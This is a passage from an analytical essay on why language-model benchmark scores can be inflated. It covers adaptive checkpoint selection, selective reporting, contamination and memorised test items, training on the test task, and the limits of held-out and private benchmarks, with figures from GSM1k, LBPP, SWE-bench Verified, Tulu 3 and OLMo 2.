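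Much of the correlation also comes from comparing very unequal models. Epoch AI warns that almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, which raises the correlations. Among closer competitors, benchmarks agree less:

| Collection | Benchmarks | Effective number, all models | Effective number, top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Extended Open LLM suite | 12 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
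| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

These are Wang's figures, and the pattern isn't universal. On a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, the effective number was 7.1 for all 49 models and 5.7 for the top ones. Sha and Zhao found a more extreme disagreement among 188 well-known models, where those that did better on MATH tended to do worse on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The correlation was −0.64, compared with about +0.5 among all 4,576 models. When two scores have a correlation of −0.64, no weighted average of them can have a correlation above 0.42 with both. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90 per cent of the variation on five benchmarks to one general factor. But it reports almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, though some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models.

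Some of the disagreement reflects what developers work on. When Epoch AI removed the general factor from its data, the largest remaining pattern was strength in computer tasks combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models showed this pattern most, which fits the company's focus on coding agents, though the pattern was only borderline significant.

A developer's own variants are presumably much more alike than the models on a public leaderboard, so the overlap between benchmarks should protect the benchmarks less. Correlated skill also doesn't imply correlated luck. Two arithmetic tests may measure the same ability, but a variant that is lucky on the items in one is no more likely to be lucky on the items in the other. If all the variants are equally good, a developer watching both tests sees two independent sets of lucky scores, however correlated the tests are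 on a leaderboard. Correlation does help a developer who ignores differences small enough to be noise. Only real improvements then count as records, and if those usually show up on all the benchmarks together, there are few extra ways to lead. The effective number is thus a poor substitute for *d* in the theorem, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how large the frontier capacity of real families of models is.

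### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer who has run many benchmarks can also choose which results to show. Leaving a benchmark out after seeing the score amounts to giving it a weight of zero. This can matter more than how the remaining benchmarks are weighted. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found that dropping MMLU-Pro, which ranks models almost the same way as another benchmark, moved the leader to fourth place. When they kept only three benchmarks that overlapped little, five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten.

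Choosing which benchmarks to publish can inflate scores even if the developer has only one model and tests it once. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 70 per cent on each of 20 benchmarks, each with 500 items. If the developer publishes only the five highest scores, they will be about 2.5 points too high on average. If it instead tested 100 independent, equally good variants, picked the one with the highest average over all 20 benchmarks and published all 20 of its scores, they would be only about 1.1 points too high on average. If it did both, the published scores would be about 3.6 points too high. Real benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a developer would more likely publish the ones on which it leads its rivals, and it would then also benefit when rivals scored low by chance.

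Choosing which scores to report can mislead even when luck plays no part, because a model may really be better on the benchmarks its developer chooses and worse on the rest. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) gives an example with two standard methods and 66 datasets. Gradient-boosted trees did better on average, but an author who reported only the five most favourable datasets could make logistic regression look better. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that the choice of datasets could distort a forecasting method's apparent performance even as the number of reported datasets grew.

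*GardenBench* (2026) says that AI companies publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and don't disclose weaker results. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists selective reporting among the effects of competition for top scores. Neither paper measures how many results companies withhold, which would require access to their internal records.

Reported scores are hard to check from public records. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases. Different settings can produce different scores, and 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them, so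 these differences don't prove that anyone chose the flattering figure.

The best evidence against widespread distortion is still the null result in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which counts a benchmark as "optimised-for" if any frontier company has ever published a score on it. The test therefore compares two groups of benchmarks across the industry. It does not compare all the results each company obtained with those it published. If one company omits a benchmark that its rivals report, that benchmark still counts as optimised-for. Testing a model on new items for a published benchmark would expose the luck in its score, but not which other benchmarks the developer had run and left out.

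## What new and withheld tests show about language models

If adaptive selection has inflated a language model's score, the model should do worse on fresh items from the same source than on the old ones, even if its training data contained none of the old ones. The gap should grow with the number of queries. An ideal study would have fresh items, a log of the developer's queries and full knowledge of the training data. Nobody seems to have published such a study for a frontier model, so the evidence comes from studies that have one or two of the three.

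Other causes also lower scores on new tests, but they leave different traces.

| Cause of the high old score | Fresh items from the same source | New kind of item for the same skill | Distinguishing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | Score falls | Score falls | Gap grows with the number of queries |
| Contamination | Score falls | Score falls | Model can reproduce the test items |
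| Practice on that type of task | Score holds | Score may fall | Equal practice removes the lead |

If the new items are harder than the old ones, even models trained before the old test existed will do worse on them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) lists contamination and overtraining on the task, but not selection, as the main sources of inflated scores.

### New questions for old benchmarks

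The most careful rebuilt benchmark is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They designed it to match GSM8K, the school mathematics test that OpenAI published in 2021. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem, and the team discarded it if their answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after these checks and a final cut to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

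The researchers then checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models trained only on data that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

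Some other models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models lost little or nothing. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 fell 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Choosing the luckiest of many models probably can't explain the largest drops. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and if 10,000 independent models each had a true accuracy of 60 per cent, the best would score about 5 points too high by chance. To look for contamination, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned more tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Mixtral-8x22B and its chat version were at opposite extremes of this measure but had similar drops. Math-Shepherd,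 a Mistral model trained with feedback on its reasoning steps, had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text a fairly low probability.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably not the full explanation. They suggest that developers may also have collected training data resembling the benchmark, or chosen their final checkpoints by benchmark score. Choosing checkpoints this way is adaptive selection, but they had no query counts to test whether it happened.

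GSM1k is also too small to detect slight inflation in the best models' scores. For a model with 95 per cent accuracy, the difference between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If a developer chose the highest scorer on GSM8K from 100 equally good, independent models, that model's score would be only about 1.5 points too high, and the inflation would be smaller if the candidates were similar checkpoints. Noise could hide inflation of that size, especially if the GSM1k problems are slightly easier.

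LBPP, another rebuilt test from 2024, is harder to interpret. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* describes how researchers at Cohere asked annotators for Python problems that a strong model could not solve, so lower scores were expected. GPT-4o scored 90 per cent on HumanEval, the older programming test, but 63 on LBPP. Comparing models with the same HumanEval score is more informative. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Codestral all scored 82 on HumanEval, but 53, 49 and 40 on LBPP. With 161 problems, each LBPP score has a standard error of about 4 points, so only the difference between Codestral and GPT-4 is clearly larger than the noise. Codestral may have been tuned towards HumanEval, or it may be better at short, simple problems.

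In an experiment from the same paper, the researchers added evol-instruct, a popular collection of machine-written coding exercises, to the training data of a Cohere model. The model's HumanEval score rose by 9 points, its score on a similar older test rose by 2, and its LBPP score did not change. Many HumanEval problems closely resemble exercises in that collection. A developer who judged datasets by HumanEval would keep this one, even though the large gain didn't carry over to harder problems.

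Newer tests often alter existing tasks, which takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark for AI agents. In a rerun for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 per cent of the original tasks and 62.5 per cent of the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Even drops this large are ambiguous on so few tasks, because luck can raise the original scores. If 100 models each had a true accuracy of 80 per cent and their results were independent, the top scorer on 89 tasks would on average exceed its true accuracy by about 11 points. The alterations may also have made the tasks harder, and neither developer has published how often it queried the benchmark.

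When Ettinger and colleagues evaluated Olmo 3, they scored twelve base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) on GSM8K and GSM Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in GSM8K-style problems. Every model scored lower on GSM Symbolic, by 17.5 to 28.3 points, but the ranking barely changed, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places. A harder test would produce this kind of large, fairly even drop with a stable ranking. However, GSM Symbolic is part of the Olmo team's mathematics average, so it was not an untouched test for Olmo 3.

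### Answers in the training data

Contest problems published after a model was trained can't have been in its training data. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early comparison using problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten of the older problems and none of the ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard, a split this complete would occur by chance less than once in 180,000 times.

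Selection can't plausibly raise a score from zero to ten, so memorised solutions are the likelier explanation. A drop of a few points would be much harder to interpret, because both contamination and selection raise scores on older problems. Developers can score checkpoints only on problems that already exist.

Text that a model reproduces from memory is stronger evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had been in its input. The study covered 20 benchmarks and recalculated the scores with all the leaked items marked wrong.

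| Base model | Developer | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. One of its outputs reproduced a typo from HumanEval, "examble", which leaves little doubt that the test was in its training data. But the recalculated score overstates how much the leak helped, because it gives no credit for leaked problems the model could have solved anyway.

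ERNIE's published score on GSM8K was 91.2 per cent, or 17.2 per cent with the leaked problems marked wrong. Those 17.2 points came from the 19.9 per cent of problems that it did not reproduce, so it solved about 86 per cent of them, compared with about 92 per cent of the leaked ones. If the two groups are equally hard, the leak added roughly 5 points to the score, not the full 74-point difference. It could have added more, because the matching rule was strict and ERNIE may also have memorised some of the problems counted as clean.

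Memorising test items seems to help a model mainly on those items. *Hubble* (2025) planted test examples in training data and found that the models did not generalise from them to near-identical partner sentences. A leak would therefore lead to lower scores on fresh items than on the original ones, as would choosing models by their scores on the original test.

A model may also know rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go, but the hidden tests check this. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges from the tests. An automatic judge also found such rules in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Choosing checkpoints by total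 score would not normally teach a model such exact rules, so this one was more likely exposed to the tests in some form.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI cited faulty tests and contamination as its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

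The company had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task had never mentioned, while others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If all the faulty tasks are unsolvable without inside knowledge, a model without it can't score much above 84 per cent, and the best published score was 80.9.

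For the contamination check, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, changing its approach over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or the original human repairs. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the reviewers thought almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and that it remembered from the software's release notes. If remembered details explained all 31 solutions, they would account for about 6 points of its score, as much as the best published score had risen in the preceding six months.

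OpenAI does not mention selection among checkpoints as a reason for retiring SWE-bench Verified, so the retirement is not evidence that internal queries wore out the benchmark. Selection and memorisation can still reinforce each other, because picking variants by score favours those that have memorised more release notes and so pass more of the faulty tests.

### Practice for the exam

A model can also score higher on a benchmark by training on the same type of task, without ever seeing the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*) call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as cheating. The term covers multiple-choice exercises in the training data and data mixtures that developers chose because they did well on benchmarks in ablations. By this definition, adaptive selection can itself be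 a form of training on the test task.

They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens, then fitted the formula

accuracy = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + noise

Here *C* is compute, *c* is the point where a model starts to beat chance, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

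The researchers then trained every model on the same data for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones only a little, which reduced the newer models' lead to half a point on each benchmark, too small to be statistically significant.

The reverse experiment supports this explanation. Only copies of the older models were given practice, and they beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead.

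Results on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, suggest that memorised questions are a less likely cause. In the usual format for these benchmarks, a model's answer is the full text to which it assigns the highest probability, and old and new models did about equally well at equal compute. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. A model that had memorised the questions would probably have done better in both formats, so the newer models seem to have learned the lettered format.

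None of this is an adaptivity gap, but the experiment sets a loose limit on how much the newer models gained from luck on specific test questions. If selection on the particular MMLU and GSM8K questions had also given them several points, some of that advantage would probably have survived the extra training. The comparison would miss luck that older and newer models shared, and the extra training may have erased some of the newer models' lucky gains.

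*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that the adjustment's result depends heavily on the evaluator's choice of practice data. It proposes instead letting each model practise on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers. To check that this did not just fit the models to those questions, the researchers had them practise on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, and the result held up.

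Hardt considers unequal preparation one of the main strains on benchmarks today. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he compares a weak student who crammed well with a better student who prepared less. He is concerned mainly with rankings rather than scores. He thinks rankings made benchmarks work, and they used to be very stable. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that was similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as they could make it. After retraining, the main ImageNet-era designs ranked the same on it as on ImageNet. Unequal preparation undermines this stability, and so do benchmarks that combine many tasks, where even adding weak models can change the order at the top.

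### Benchmarks kept back until the end

*Tulu 3*, Ai2's recipe for teaching language models to follow instructions, provides the best evidence of what happens when a developer tunes on some benchmarks and runs others only at the end. Ai2 matched each development benchmark with an unseen one for the same skill. The unseen tests are often much harder, so the size of each gain is more informative than the scores.

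| Change to the model | Development benchmark | Gain | Unseen benchmark | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later training stages, 8 billion parameters | MATH | +12.2 | DeepMind Mathematics | +3.1 |
| Later training stages, 70 billion parameters | MATH | +9.3 | DeepMind Mathematics | +0.1 |
| Later training stages, 8 billion | IFEval | +9.6 | IFEval-OOD | +6.7 |
| Adding "persona" training data, 8 billion | IFEval | +19.2 | IFEval-OOD | −0.4 |
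| Later training stages, 8 billion | Average of five | +3.9 | Average of five | +2.5 |
| Later training stages, 70 billion | Average of five | +2.6 | Average of five | +3.4 |

On average, the later training stages helped on unseen tests about as much as on familiar ones. IFEval was one exception. It covers 25 kinds of checkable instruction, and IFEval-OOD covers 52 different ones, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. The persona data raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not improve performance on the new instructions. The researchers conclude that models in general, including other companies', overfit to the particular instructions in IFEval.

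In mathematics, the researchers suspect the models' habit of writing in LaTeX, a typesetting code that MATH often requires for answers. The trained models also used it on the DeepMind problems, where it interfered with their reasoning and caused scoring errors. The models had learned the development tests' types of instruction and answer format, so neither exception looks like luck on particular items.

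*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) repeats the exercise for base models, with six development benchmarks and four withheld ones. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 beat its predecessor by 8.0 points on the development average and 18.6 on the withheld average. Much of the withheld gain comes from GSM8K, a mathematics test, and the team had deliberately added mathematics data. The withheld gain is still 11.5 points without GSM8K, so the team's claim that development gains "largely translate" to unseen tests is fair.

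Comparisons with other companies' models are less flattering. The table shows OLMo 2's lead, in points, calculated from the published scores.

| OLMo 2 model | Compared with | Lead on six development benchmarks | Lead on four withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| 13 billion | Mistral Nemo 12B | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| 13 billion | Gemma 2 9B | +1.5 | −1.2 |
| 13 billion | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 | −10.0 |

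OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 tie on the benchmarks that Ai2 used for its decisions, but Qwen leads by ten points on the four that Ai2 withheld. Ai2's choices may have favoured its development suite, but it is equally possible that Qwen's developers tuned on the withheld benchmarks, or that Qwen is simply better at mathematics and exam questions. Ai2 says it can't guarantee that other developers didn't use those benchmarks during development, and it asks them all to declare which tests they monitor.

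GSM8K could have provided a direct estimate of the adaptivity gap. When the team noticed that its model was weak at mathematics, it used 200 of the 1,319 test problems for development and reserved the other 1,119 for the final score. Because both parts have the same source, comparing the two scores would show how much the team's decisions had fitted the 200 problems, although a score on so few has a standard error of about 3 points. The main results table gives only the score on the reserved part.

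### Do the largest developers have the largest gaps?

If concentrated selection were the main cause of inflated scores, the developers who run the most evaluations should have the largest gaps between their scores on the old and new problems. But on GSM1k, the frontier models had small gaps, and the larger gaps were mostly among smaller or more specialised models. Zhang and colleagues also tested several little-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many did much worse on the new problems. That leaderboard was open to anyone, so its top entries had been selected from a large crowd's submissions. Spreading the work across many teams evidently did not prevent inflated scores.

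LBPP loosely fits this pattern, since GPT-4 kept more of its score than Codestral did. The leaks in base models have no obvious relation to company size. Baidu and Tencent are both very large, but they are at opposite ends of the table.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against the argument than they seem. Luck can add little to the score of a model that solves 95 per cent of school problems. Such a model may also have learned enough arithmetic to solve fresh problems whether or not it had memorised the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour this second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination. They also consider whether frontier developers clean their data more carefully. Any of these could hide a small effect of selection.

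GSM8K may also be a poor benchmark for studying this problem. By 2024, the best models were close to its maximum score, and their developers presumably cared more about harder tests. Many of those tests have so few items that choosing models by their scores would inflate the scores more. A fair test would use new items for a benchmark that developers still cared about, and would compare developers whose models are about equally good but who had run the benchmark very different numbers of times. No such comparison seems to exist.

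### What a private test protects against

People who run machine-learning contests worry more about leaks than about overuse. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), who have long experience at Kaggle, say the 2019 studies of ImageNet and Kaggle deeply surprised them. They conclude that overfitting was not the main problem. Leakage kept occurring, even in contests with careful organisers. In a contest to detect alien radio signals, the organisers had stored the artificial signals at a different numerical precision from the background, and the difference revealed the answers. Every major language model the team tested also held a great deal of information about Kaggle's standard test sets.

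Sculley and colleagues base their ranking of the dangers on the record, and how far that record applies is disputed. Their remedy would still help against both problems. They want a steady supply of new tasks for many independent teams to attempt at the same time and within a fixed period. A test that is soon replaced has little time to wear out. Most of them worked for Kaggle, which runs such contests, but their reasoning doesn't depend on who the host is.

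They also propose treating a test as leaked as soon as somebody puts it online or sends it to a model. The second condition matters because evaluators usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer can record all the questions, which may later enter its training data. A test therefore stays fully private only if evaluators run it on computers that the developer can't access.

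Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions and answers secret but publishing what it measures and how its makers checked it. Secrecy makes contamination less likely and stops developers from studying individual mistakes, but adaptive selection is still possible if developers can submit often and see their scores.

ARC Prize, with its roughly 10,000 scores on 100 private tasks, shows how much choosing the best of many scores could inflate the result on a small test. If all the entries had been independent and equally good, with an accuracy of 50 per cent, the best would have scored about 19 points too high. Real entries differ in quality and share many mistakes, so the true inflation is probably far lower. Keeping the tasks secret would not reduce it. Limiting submissions would help somewhat, and scoring only the final entry on a second private set would remove the inflation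 from the published result.

Some private tests draw new items for every submission. A model variant that was lucky on one draw has no advantage on the next, so small lucky gains don't accumulate over many rounds. The highest of many scores still overstates the winner's ability, so the organisers would need to score the winner again on a new draw.

Developers can also avoid a private test by reporting results on public data instead. The organisers of GLUE, an older collection of language tasks, withhold the official test labels. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the checkpoint that scored highest on GLUE's public development set and reported results on that same set.

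Secrecy also makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers could read the tests in SWE-bench Verified and see that many rejected correct answers. If only a benchmark's owner can read the items, outsiders must trust the owner to look for such faults. Truong and colleagues add that some owners sell access or advice to the companies whose models they rank, which gives them a reason to shape the test in a client's favour.
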